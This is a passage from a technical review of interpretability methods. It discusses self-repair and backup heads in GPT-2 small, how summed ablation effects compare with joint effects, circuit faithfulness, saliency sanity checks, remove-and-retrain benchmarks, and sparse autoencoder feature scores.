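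*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the effect of removing heads is hidden by self-repair in the indirect-object task. In the normal run, the three name movers directly contributed 2.52 to a logit difference of 2.57, but setting their activations to zero lowered the difference by only 0.28. The table compares sums with joint effects for these heads and the eight backup name movers.

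| Ablated heads | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating either group alone did little damage, and within each group the sum of the single-head effects was slightly higher than the joint effect. Most of the non-additivity came from the interaction between the groups. The two groups' separate effects add up to 0.58, which leaves an interaction of 0.72, more than the sum of all eleven single-head effects. A random set of eleven heads was roughly additive, so the sum fails because of what these particular heads do, not just because of how many were ablated.

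### Finding backups after removing the name movers

A backup can be impossible to detect in the normal run, even with perfect measurements. Gong and colleagues prove this with a construction equivalent to

output = q + (1 − q) · b

where q is the main component and b is the backup. Both are 1 in the normal run. The gradient with respect to b is 1 − q = 0, and ablating b leaves the output at 1, so b looks exactly like a component with no connection to the output. Once q is 0, however, the output depends entirely on b.

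This argument applies to scores based on a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. It does not apply to Integrated Gradients if the path moves both components together. In that case, Integrated Gradients gives each component a score of 0.5, as it did for the saturating function.

Conditional co-ablation measures each head's ablation effect twice, first in the normal network and then with the name movers already ablated, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. This growth includes every interaction between the head and the name movers, but measuring it takes only two runs per head plus two shared runs, one of the normal network and one with only the name movers ablated.

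Gong and colleagues tested whether this ranking put the eight documented backups above the other 133 heads. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best attribution score from the normal run, a version of attribution patching with the gradient-blocking correction of Kramár and colleagues, reached only 67%. The change in the same gradient-based score after removing the name movers matched the 94%, so the main problem was taking gradients only in the normal run. Even in the normal run, ranking heads by how closely their output size varied with that of the name movers reached 93%.

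Two checks make a trivial explanation unlikely. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal damaged the output about as much as ablating the name movers. Removing these sets put the backups above other heads only 40% of the time, compared with 94% for the name movers. Holding the LayerNorm scaling at its normal values raised the 94% to 98%, so rescaling didn't create the pattern.

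The method still falls far short of identifying all the backups. Its top eight heads include only four of the documented backups, and its top twenty include six. The evidence beyond this circuit is also weaker. In twelve further tests on four sets of heads, the rank correlation between the growth scores and a separate measure of repair was positive in eleven tests but averaged only 0.12.

### Repair without a reaction

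Ahmad and colleagues argue that later components already oppose an earlier one in the normal run, in proportion to its signal, and that ablating the earlier component merely removes this opposition. They dispute the common description of backups as dormant parts that switch on when something breaks.

A single ablation can't separate the two accounts, so they varied its strength. Each prompt has a partner with the opposite answer, such as a true statement paired with a false one. If a component's activation is a on the prompt and a′ on its partner, the dose for a replacement value v is

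λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

The dose is 1 in the normal run, 0 halfway between the two activations and −1 at the partner's activation. Suppose the component's activation is 3 in the normal run, on a true statement, and 1 on the partner, a false statement. Replacing the activation with the average, 2, gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −2, well beyond the dose for the false statement. Experimenters could describe either replacement as removing the component, even though the two changes are quite different.

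For each later component r, Ahmad and colleagues measured its effect on the answer at several doses and fitted a line:

effect of r = own effect + γ · λ

A component with a negative γ counters the earlier signal, and one with a positive γ passes it on. The tests covered neurons and other small components in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. Of the 81 components that the earlier signal could reach, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the doses in between, depending on the model.

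These results are evidence against a sudden switch, but they don't show that the relationship is exactly linear. Curved fits predicted the responses at the same intermediate doses better than a straight line did, and the responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the mix of negative and positive slopes may not be typical.

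Data from the other two papers support a proportional response in GPT-2 small. As Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs by 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the average effect of ablating a documented backup rose in nearly equal steps, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

Much of the compensation also comes from heads that are not labeled as backups. After Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11, and that of the remaining 133 heads rose by 1.17. Ahmad and colleagues found by far the steepest slope, −0.89, in the negative name mover L10H7, which has less to suppress when the name movers are gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating L10H7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the normal run but lowers it by 0.27 after the name movers are ablated. That change of 1.52 is larger than the changes for all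 eight backups combined.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the small effect of ablating a name mover may accurately measure a large contribution minus the opposition it triggers, and needn't be a sign of hidden importance. But the sum still omits the pair's interaction, which is roughly the change of −γ in the later component's effect when the earlier signal is reduced from a dose of 1 to 0. This is true whether the later component reacts to damage or was opposing the signal all along.

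### Which backup heads respond?

Gong and colleagues count all eight documented backups as correct answers in their test, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that several of these heads hardly respond when the name movers are ablated. For each head, the table gives Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements of the effect of ablating it before and after the three name movers are ablated. It also gives the slope from Ahmad and colleagues, who altered only the two name movers in layer 9.

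| Backup head | Effect in the normal run | Effect without name movers | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | −0.36 | 0.24 | −0.127 |
| L10H2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | −0.084 |
| L10H6 | 0.18 | 0.27 | −0.012 (not significant) |
| L11H9 | 0.05 | 0.11 | −0.018 |
| L9H7 | 0.34 | 0.36 | not tested |
| L10H1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | −0.004 (not significant) |
| L9H0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | not tested |
| L10H10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.018 |

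Wang and colleagues described four of these heads as similar to name movers: L10H10, L10H6, L10H1 and L9H0. Only L10H6 becomes noticeably more important. No name mover is in an earlier layer than L9H0 or L9H7, so ablating the name movers can't change the outputs of these two heads. Their effects could still grow, but only if later layers responded differently to the same outputs.

The papers disagree less than they seem to, because a ranking can do well overall without placing every backup component near the top. The remaining disagreement could come from differences in the values used to replace removed components or in how the output is measured.

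Gong and colleagues normally replaced activations with zero. When they used averages instead, a backup head outranked another head 97% of the time, and when they used randomly drawn activations, it did so 96% of the time, so the replacement value doesn't seem to matter much. However, they took these activations from sentences that still contained a repeated name, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues took theirs from sentences with three different names, so the test doesn't completely rule out an effect of the replacement value.

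The difference in how the two studies measured output seems a more likely explanation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tracked only the logit difference between the two names. Gong and colleagues used a squared measure of changes across the whole vocabulary, and less than 1% of each backup head's effect on this measure was in the direction that separates the two names. A head could therefore score well for growth on the squared measure while barely changing the logit difference.

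The slopes support this explanation. Ahmad and colleagues also used the logit difference, but took replacement values from sentences with the two names swapped. The two heads with the steepest slopes, L11H2 and L10H2, also showed the largest growth in effect in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements. The agreement is weaker for L10H6. Measuring each head's growth with both output measures and both kinds of replacement would settle the question.

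### Removing repeated layers

The effect of removing several layers together can depend on which layers are removed as well as how many. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, trained a language model called Accordion that can run layers 7 to 18 twice in succession. The second run of a layer uses the same weights and adds another update to the residual stream. They removed some of these second-run updates and measured how much worse the model predicted 1,800 documents. The table gives the increase in loss per token, in thousandths of a nat (a unit of log-probability).

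| Layers with no second run | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Joint effect as share of sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | 24.65 | 8.07 | 33% |
| 10, 11, 12 | 19.79 | 3.61 | 18% |
| 13, 14, 15 | 8.00 | 1.23 | 15% |
| 16, 17, 18 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 29% |
| 7, 11, 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 | 101% |
| 8, 12, 16 | 15.27 | 15.81 | 103% |
| 9, 13, 17 | 12.15 | 12.19 | 100% |
| 10, 14, 18 | 9.56 | 9.13 | 96% |
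| 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 | 28.47 | 23.83 | 84% |
| All twelve | 53.30 | 13.38 | 25% |

The sums were almost exact for three spaced layers but three to seven times too large for three adjacent ones. Distance doesn't fully explain the difference, since the groups also contain different layers. Even among adjacent pairs, the joint effect of removing both layers was 47% of the sum for layers 10 and 11 but 97% for layers 9 and 10. For layers 9 and 11, which aren't adjacent, it was 114%.

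Removing the second run of every other layer also did more damage than removing all twelve second runs. Training may partly explain this. Accordion was trained to work with none of these layers repeated, or with the first 3, 6, 9 or 12 repeated. Removing all twelve second runs therefore leaves a sequence of layers used in training, while removing every other one, or just one, produces a sequence that was not. The effects of single removals may be large partly because each one disrupts a sequence used in training. If so, their sum overstates the effect of removing all twelve.

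This can't be the only cause, because removing the second runs of layers 10 to 12 while keeping those of layers 13 to 18 also creates an untrained sequence, but the joint effect of that removal was only 18% of the sum. The low percentages don't establish self-repair either. As Zhang, Ding and colleagues point out, doing so would require measuring how later layers change after a removal.

### Circuit faithfulness as joint ablation

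Researchers who propose a circuit usually test it by ablating everything outside it, and they call the circuit faithful if the remaining network still behaves normally. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that this test is a joint ablation of the excluded components. For the indirect-object circuit, ablating the 118 heads outside it reduced the logit difference by 1.44.

The faithfulness test is relevant to summed scores because a circuit search often excludes many components with small scores, which can still have a large joint effect. A good result shows that the excluded components together matter little while the circuit is intact. It is much weaker evidence that the scores inside the circuit add up, because the test never ablates the circuit's own components.

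The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, puts faithfulness on a common scale:

faithfulness = (M with only the circuit active − M with everything ablated) / (M of the full network − M with everything ablated)

M is again the measure of the behaviour. A ratio of 1 means the circuit performs like the full network, and 0 means it does no better than the network with everything ablated. MIB calculates this ratio for circuits of many sizes. One of its summary measures rewards high ratios, and another rewards ratios close to 1. The ratio can exceed 1 if the ablated components were harming performance, so the two measures can favour different circuits.

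The three joint effects in GPT-2 small show how interactions affect this ratio. Counting only attention heads, the faithfulness of the 26-head circuit is (3.68 − 1.44)/3.68 = 0.61, and that of the other 118 heads is (3.68 − 4.75)/3.68 = −0.29. If the two groups didn't interact, these values would add up to 1, but they add up to 0.32. A faithfulness of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that the circuit accounts for 61% of the behaviour and the other heads for 39%.

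A circuit that passes this test can still respond wrongly to further damage, so Wang and colleagues also compared how the circuit and the full network respond to the same ablation. Gong and colleagues made this comparison for a circuit without the backups. Its response to losing the name movers differed from the full network's by 0.47. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation reduced the difference to 0.24. However, a circuit can match the full network on this measure with the wrong heads. Adding eight heads chosen only for their large effects after the name movers were removed reduced the difference to 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup.

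### When separate effects add up

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a limit on the interaction between one component and everything that bypasses it:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in what bypasses it) × (maximum curvature of the later layers)

The interaction between two components, like the cross terms in the Taylor expansion, is zero if the later layers respond linearly. It is mostly zero in transformers that researchers compile from short programs. The same reasoning applies to two heads in one layer, since both add their outputs to the same residual stream. The change in each component is the distance between its activations on the normal and contrasting prompts. If both changes are halved and the curvature stays the same, the interaction falls to about a quarter of its size, while the single effects fall only to about half. Sums should therefore be more accurate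 for small changes.

One test for interactions between components measured each head's effect in two ways, by ablating the head in the normal run and by restoring it in the contrasting run. Without interactions, the two effects would be the same. In GPT-2 small, the rankings from the two measurements had a correlation of 0.996 on a subject-verb task where the prompts differ by one word. On the indirect-object task, the correlation was 0.92 when the contrasting sentence swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names fell to 0.15.

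Restoring and ablating the same head can have effects of very different sizes. With three unrelated names, restoring the name mover L9H9 raises the logit difference by 2.58, but ablating it in the normal run lowers the difference by only 0.29. Restoring L5H5 raises the difference by only 0.02, while ablating it lowers the difference by 1.08, because L5H5 helps only when later heads can use its information.

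Choosing very similar prompts makes the sums more accurate but narrows what they measure. Both the normal sentence and the one with exchanged names contain a repeated name, so the detection of repetition changes little between them. L5H5 has the second-largest effect of any head when the comparison uses three unrelated names, but it is not among the top 26 when the comparison uses exchanged names. An analyst can therefore get nearly additive effects by choosing a comparison that leaves out the part of the computation where components interact.

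### Is joint ablation a fair standard?

Joint ablation can put a network into states that never occur in normal use. Replacement values that are each ordinary can still form an unnatural combination. If half the heads have activations from one sentence and the rest respond to another, later layers receive a mixture that no sentence would produce. Average activations may not correspond to any sentence. When Ahmad and colleagues placed mean ablation on their dose scale, the average fell outside the range between the two paired sentences for 40% of pairs at the name mover L9H6 and for 8% at L9H9.

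This may help explain why ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small did less damage than ablating the 26-head circuit. When every head's activation comes from the same contrasting sentence, the heads are at least consistent with each other. If the normal logit difference was near the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues reported, ablating every head left it at about −0.1, with almost no preference between the names, while ablating only the circuit left it at about −1.2, a clear preference for the wrong name. The second result reflects both the loss of the circuit's contribution and misleading output from the remaining heads.

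Whether the unusual activations caused by joint ablation make the comparison unfair depends on the claim. If the claim is that switching off forty features will lower the output by a certain amount, ablating them together tests it directly, and the prediction should account for any unusual activations that result. If the claim is that these features produced most of an answer in the normal run, joint ablation is weaker evidence, because the change in output also depends on how the rest of the network responds to their absence.

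To test a claim about the normal run, an analyst can check whether the result holds under other reasonable replacement values and whether the effect grows smoothly as the replacement gets stronger. Ablating random groups of the same size also helps separate the effect of the chosen components from general damage. Gong and colleagues' eleven-head result is more convincing because the random set in their experiments was roughly additive.

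## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

The last two sections used ablation to check attribution scores, but self-repair and unnatural activations can distort ablation results too. When the scores and ablation results disagree, either could be wrong. To avoid this problem, researchers can generate data in which only certain inputs determine the label, or set the network's weights by hand, and then check whether the scores identify the right parts.

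Inputs that a function ignores are especially useful for testing sums. Whatever the baseline, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give such an input a score of zero, and ablating it changes nothing. Any nonzero total that a method assigns to a group of these inputs is therefore error.

### Randomising the network

The best-known early test specified much less about the right answer in advance. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) required only that an explanation of a trained network change when random numbers replace the network's weights. They randomised image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new map of pixel scores with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network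 trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained network.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. The rank correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The absolute scores stayed similar, however, and a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Gradient times input multiplies a gradient by the input, and Integrated Gradients multiplies one by the input's difference from a baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero in any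 network, and a bright pixel tends to get a large positive or negative score. A sum of absolute scores over part of an image may therefore reflect the brightness of that part more than what the network has learned.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images could explain some of the failures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network and a trained one may both respond to it, and a correct method would then give similar maps for both. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks that avoid this problem, including one in which each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The maps for an untrained network highlighted both photographs, while those for the trained network highlighted only the espresso. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed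 the original test, showed this difference, as did plain gradients.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a map of random numbers does extremely well on the parameter test. The usual measure of similarity between two maps depends on their covariance, which is near zero for unrelated noise, so the maps count as very different and noisy methods gain an advantage. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also raises the possibility that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier.

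Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should not change completely when layers are randomised. If a pixel has no effect on the output of the lower layers, it cannot affect the layers above them, whether their weights are trained or random. Connections that skip layers also carry much of the signal past a randomised layer. In a ResNet-34 image classifier, the 1,000 logits before and after randomising one layer were clearly correlated. In their comparison, Guided Backpropagation did worse than three gradient-based methods on the randomisation test, but much better when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction.

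The randomisation test can expose a method that ignores the network, but it can't rank the methods that pass. It is even less useful for checking sums, because doubling every score would double every total but leave the rank correlations unchanged.

### Removing pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tests whether high-scoring pixels carry information. Deleting pixels and rerunning the same network gives an unclear answer, because the network was not trained on images with missing pixels. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still there.

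In the remove-and-retrain (ROAR) test, researchers scored the pixels in every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring ones, and trained five new networks from scratch on the modified images. A good scoring method should make accuracy fall faster than removing pixels at random does. The researchers compared 18 scoring methods on three datasets, which required 540 modified sets of images.

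Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random removal at every level tested, from 10% to 90% of the pixels removed. Averaging the scores over 15 noisy copies of each image didn't help, but averaging the squared scores did far better than random removal.

The signs of the scores explain part of this. Squaring the scores, without averaging, made the three basic methods perform slightly better than random removal. Squaring ranks pixels by absolute value, so its only effect is to move strongly negative pixels from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

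The shape of the removed area also matters. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs without using attribution scores. A network retrained on images missing a random half of their pixels reached 71% accuracy, while one retrained on images missing a randomly placed rectangle covering half of the image reached only 28%. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so scattered holes are easier to fill in than one large gap.

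Blurring a map makes its high scores clump together, so it should improve the result without adding any information about the network. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's maps brought it level with the two best methods. Song and colleagues tested the effect of blurring on three datasets, with nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. Gaussian blurring lowered the retrained network's accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of the 81 comparisons. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons in ROAD, a later version of the test that removes pixels differently.

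They also prove that a map can get a perfect result while containing no information about the network. Suppose an image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the label is the value of the first. One method ranks the first pixel higher for some networks and the second for others, so removing its top pixel removes the information about the label only some of the time. With a fixed map that ranks the first pixel higher for every network, removing the top pixel always removes that information.

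ROAR therefore measures what a new network can still learn from the data, which may differ from what the original network used. Like the randomisation test, it uses only the order of the scores, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that any group of scores adds up to the right total.

### Data with irrelevant inputs

Synthetic data allow a more direct test. *ChaosMining* (2024) generated tables in which a known formula computes the target from the first few columns, and the remaining columns, 100 by default, contain random numbers. It trained small networks on 10,000 rows and checked how many of the relevant columns each method ranked at the top. It also hid small pictures in larger backgrounds and speech in one of ten audio channels.

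Plain gradients did best in nearly all of these tests, ahead of Integrated Gradients, and every method did better when the network predicted better. But a plain gradient measures how steeply the output changes with an input, not how much of the output that input accounts for. Plain gradients can be good at finding the relevant columns even though their sum can't be used to predict how the output would change if those columns were removed.

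In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) used neural networks to tell whether lung cells were infected with influenza, based on measurements of 138 small molecules and 4,896 proteins. They added 100 to 4,000 columns of random numbers, drawn to resemble the real columns, to the small-molecule data, and trained ten networks for each number of added columns.

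As the noise increased, the SHAP ranking of the real features drifted further from the ranking without noise. Even the most important small molecules tended to fall in rank relative to the proteins. Part of the drift may come from retraining, since rankings also varied between networks trained on the same data. In some runs, some top features fell to the middle of the list. The size of the drift also depended on the layer widths.

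These experiments show that noise disturbs the ranking of real features. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) measures how much of the total absolute score goes to the noise inputs. Each of its three synthetic tasks has 5,000 rows, 20 inputs and three classes. In the linear task, the class depends on weighted sums of five inputs. The sparse task also uses five inputs but includes squares, sines and products, and the interaction task uses products of pairs among six inputs. The remaining inputs in each task are noise. The table gives the noise inputs' share of the score, averaged over four repetitions. The last row shows their share if every input were scored equally.

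| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 6.6% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| SHAP | 16.0% | 40.9% | 49.6% |
| LIME | 17.2% | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 24.5% | 45.3% | 52.6% |
| Gradient times input | 29.9% | 46.1% | 53.6% |
| Equal scores | 75% | 75% | 70% |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method.

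On the sparse task, Integrated Gradients gives each noise input an average of 3.0% of the total and each relevant input 10.9%. Someone who looked only at the largest scores would mostly see relevant inputs, even though the 15 noise inputs together receive 45% of the total.

The noise inputs' share of the total grows with their number. If the average scores kept the same ratio, 100 noise inputs alongside the five relevant ones would receive 85% of the total, and 1,000 would receive 98%. These figures are only illustrative, because a network trained with more noise inputs would have different scores. But they suggest why many small absolute scores are weak evidence that a computation is spread over many parts.

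Signed scores would do better if the noise scores had random signs and no shared bias. The sum of 15 such scores would typically be about a quarter of the sum of their absolute values, and for 1,000 scores it would be about 3%.

### Does the network use the planted cause?

The designer of such a test knows which inputs determine the labels, but the trained network may use others. If it does, a nonzero score for a noise input may correctly describe the network.

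Claborne and colleagues suspect that this happened in their experiments, which used only 60 samples. With so few samples, the most predictive of 4,000 columns of random numbers would typically have a correlation of about 0.47 with infection by chance. A network trained on these samples would therefore be likely to use such a column.

Katakam's networks probably used some of the noise inputs too. They reached 100% accuracy on the training rows of the sparse and interaction tasks but only about 85% on new rows. Some training labels contradict the rule because Katakam added random errors to them. To memorise those labels, a network has to distinguish the affected rows from similar ones, and the noise inputs help it do so. Katakam scores only the test rows that the network classified correctly, which excludes cases where noise led to a wrong answer but not cases where the network responded to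 noise and still got the right answer.

The low noise shares of AGOP-IxG are hard to interpret because the method passes each gradient through a filter built from the gradients of all training rows. The filter strengthens directions that matter on many rows and removes those that rarely matter. If the network relied on a noise input for one particular row, the filter would tend to hide that reliance, moving the scores closer to the data's rule but further from what the network computed. The filter also breaks any link between the sum of the scores and the output, and Katakam rescales the absolute scores to add up to 1.

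An input can also be useful without containing any information about the label. Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried the signal. They deliberately ranked the inputs in the worst order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed these inputs without retraining, but with retraining it stayed high until all 12 were gone. They concluded that testing without retraining had made a bad ranking look good.

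But the original model had a good reason to use those 12 inputs. All 16 share a source of noise that is about ten times as strong as the signal, and the uninformative inputs reveal how large the noise is, so the model can subtract it. A version with two inputs shows how this works. Let z be the signal and η the noise, with

x₁ = z/10 + η

x₂ = η

The model can recover the signal exactly as 10x₁ − 10x₂. When z and η are both 1, x₁ is 1.1 and x₂ is 1. Gradient times input gives scores of 11 and −10, which add up to the model's output of 1. By the designer's standard, x₂ is irrelevant, yet it receives 48% of the total absolute score. But setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 1 to 11, which matches its score of −10.

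The test without retraining therefore correctly measured how much the original model relied on the 12 inputs. The test with retraining correctly measured how much useful information the data still held without them, since a new model could cancel most of the shared noise by comparing the four remaining inputs.

Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the task carefully. Yona and Greenfeld designed theirs so that a network could be accurate only by using one object and ignoring the other. This works best when accuracy is high, and their networks reached 99% on altered digits but only about 77% on the pairs of photographs.

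Researchers can also check directly whether part of an input affects the network's output. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant passages to prompts that asked language models to write or summarise code, and kept only the additions that left the output unchanged. Their method, which estimates Shapley values for whole passages of the prompt, gave these additions negligible scores.

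However, an unchanged output doesn't guarantee that the right score is zero. The Shapley value also counts what a passage contributes when other passages are missing, so the right score for an added passage that repeated part of the instructions could be positive, as it is for either input of the saturating function. The check works for passages that would contribute nothing in any combination.

When the noise is synthetic, the experimenter can run a better check by redrawing all the noise inputs from their original distribution and measuring how much the output changes. This joint ablation avoids the usual dispute about replacement values because the noise is independent of everything else, so each redrawn row is as realistic as the original. If the output barely changes, a large sum of scores on the noise inputs is an error. If it changes a lot, the experimenter can compare the change with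 the sum.

### Transformers compiled from programs

Another solution is to skip training. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. For example, if the program counts how often a letter appears, one part of the transformer might do the counting and another might use the result. The parts that matter are known in advance because the compiler put them there. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, is a benchmark for methods that search for circuits, and its repository includes 129 Tracr programs.

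The components of these transformers interact unusually little. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked for interactions as they had in GPT-2, by comparing the effect of ablating a component with the effect of restoring it. In 99 of the 129 programs, the two effects differed by less than 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, the difference was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output.

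Tracr gives each variable in the program its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Changing one variable therefore affects only the operations that use it. An interaction can arise only when one of those operations also reads something else that differs between the two inputs.

For example, suppose a program outputs 1 if a text contains more a's than b's, and 0 otherwise. The normal text has three a's and one b, and the contrasting text has one a and three b's. Patching in either count alone from the contrasting text produces a tie, so the output falls from 1 to 0. Patching in both also lowers it to 0. The two single effects add up to 2, but the joint effect is 1. If the program added the counts instead of comparing them, the single effects would add up exactly to the joint effect.

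A method that does well on most compiled programs has therefore passed an easy test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who found large interactions in GPT-2 small, doubt that compiled models reflect the interactions in real transformers. InterpBench also contains transformers trained to follow known circuits. These may be more realistic, but the count of 129 does not include them.

Even in the 99 programs, adding scores across layers can give the wrong total. Compiled programs consist of steps like one component counting the a's and a second copying the count to the output. Ablating either component has as large an effect as restoring it, so the test finds no interaction. But adding their scores counts the same contribution twice, as with the heads in layers 7 and 8.

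### Reaching the same output by another route

For an ordinary trained network, nobody knows the complete answer in advance. But experimenters can first find some of the internal parts a prediction depends on, then check whether an explanation depends on them too. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) did this for image classifiers.

The insertion score is a common measure of the quality of an attribution map. The experimenter starts with a blank image, adds pixels in order from the highest-scoring to the lowest, and averages the network's probability for the original class along the way. A high score shows that the first pixels added are enough to produce the prediction, but not that the network reaches it in the same way as on the full image.

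Zhang and McMillan exploited this gap by optimising maps directly for the insertion score. On ImageNet photographs, their maps scored 0.73 with the network VGG16 and 0.85 with ResNet50, while the best existing methods they tested scored 0.49 and 0.57. But the optimised maps were fragmented and noisy. The same kind of optimisation could also make the networks recognise a requested class in an all-black image more than 90% of the time, so the pattern of the mask alone was evidently enough to drive the prediction.

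To test the route, the researchers switched off channels in the last block of layers before the classifier. For each photograph, they switched off one channel at a time, always choosing the one whose removal hurt the prediction most, until the probability of the class fell below half its original value. With those channels still off, they measured the insertion score again. The table shows how much of the score remained.

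| Map | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight existing methods | 36% to 42% | 38% to 46% |
| Optimised for insertion | 79% | 82% |
| Optimised, with activations kept close to normal | 36% | 42% |

With the chosen channels switched off, the existing methods lost more than half of their scores, as one would expect if the selected pixels worked through the same channels as the full image. The optimised map lost only about a fifth, and its score on ResNet50 was still roughly 0.70, higher than any existing method achieved with the network intact. Switching off the same number of random channels left about 99.5% of the score, so the losses came from the particular channels chosen.

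The last row shows results for a version of the optimisation that blocks any step pushing an internal activation further from its value on the full photograph. This version lost much of the extra insertion score, but its maps again depended on the original channels.

The evidence of rerouting is clear only for a map designed to maximise the score. This is a reason not to choose or train attribution methods by insertion scores alone, but it doesn't show that ordinary maps mislead in this way. The main comparison also leaves out Integrated Gradients and plain gradients, whose insertion scores were already low. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.10 on VGG16 and 0.15 on ResNet50, yet it did better than every other existing method when Zhang and McMillan removed the top pixels instead of adding them. A method that is good at finding pixels whose removal destroys a prediction can therefore be poor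 at finding pixels that are enough to produce it.

The choice of channels also depends on ablation. Zhang and McMillan set channels to zero, which can create unnatural states. Replacing them with averages instead sometimes raised the insertion score. The test was less informative for a vision transformer, where they masked image patches instead of channels. The optimised map kept 45% of its score, compared with 46% and 47% for two existing methods. Comparing internal activations with those for the full image still separated the optimised map from the others.

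## Tests on the learned features of language models

In the tests in the previous section, researchers planted the causes as columns of numbers, halves of a picture or variables in a short program, so they knew which parts should receive a score. Nobody knows this for the learned features of a language model. The features come from a second network, which reproduces the model's activations imperfectly and can divide one cause among many features. Adding up accurate scores may therefore still give a misleading total.

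### Scoring tens of thousands of features

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x, such as the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream at one token, and rewrites it as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, a unit vector with 768 entries, and fᵢ, which is never negative, is how active the feature is on this token. The constant b is the same for every token, and the error term ε is what the other terms fail to reproduce. The autoencoder is trained to keep ε small while leaving most features at zero, so a dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features with only about a hundred active on any one token.

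Let g be the gradient of the measure M with respect to x. With zero as the baseline, gradient times input becomes

score of feature i = fᵢ · (vᵢ · g)

where vᵢ · g multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. One backward pass gives g, and one matrix multiplication then gives the score of every feature in the dictionary. OpenAI's latent attribution, which a later section covers, uses much the same arithmetic.

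Multiplying both sides of the first equation by g shows what these scores add up to:

sum of all feature scores + b · g + ε · g = x · g

The right-hand side does not depend on the dictionary, so two dictionaries for the same layer can divide the total very differently but cannot change it. Any part of the total that the features miss goes to the constant or the error term. The total is still only a linear estimate of what happens when all of x goes to zero, so the interactions discussed in earlier sections remain a problem.

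### Scores for a probe, interventions on the model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared feature scores with measured effects in GPT-2 small. The study used a dictionary of 32,768 features for layer 7 and film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Xie and Al-Moubayed first trained two probes, small classifiers that predict the label from the feature activations at a sentence's last token. The linear probe reached 76% accuracy. The other probe, a neural network with 32 hidden units, reached 74% using only 116 features.

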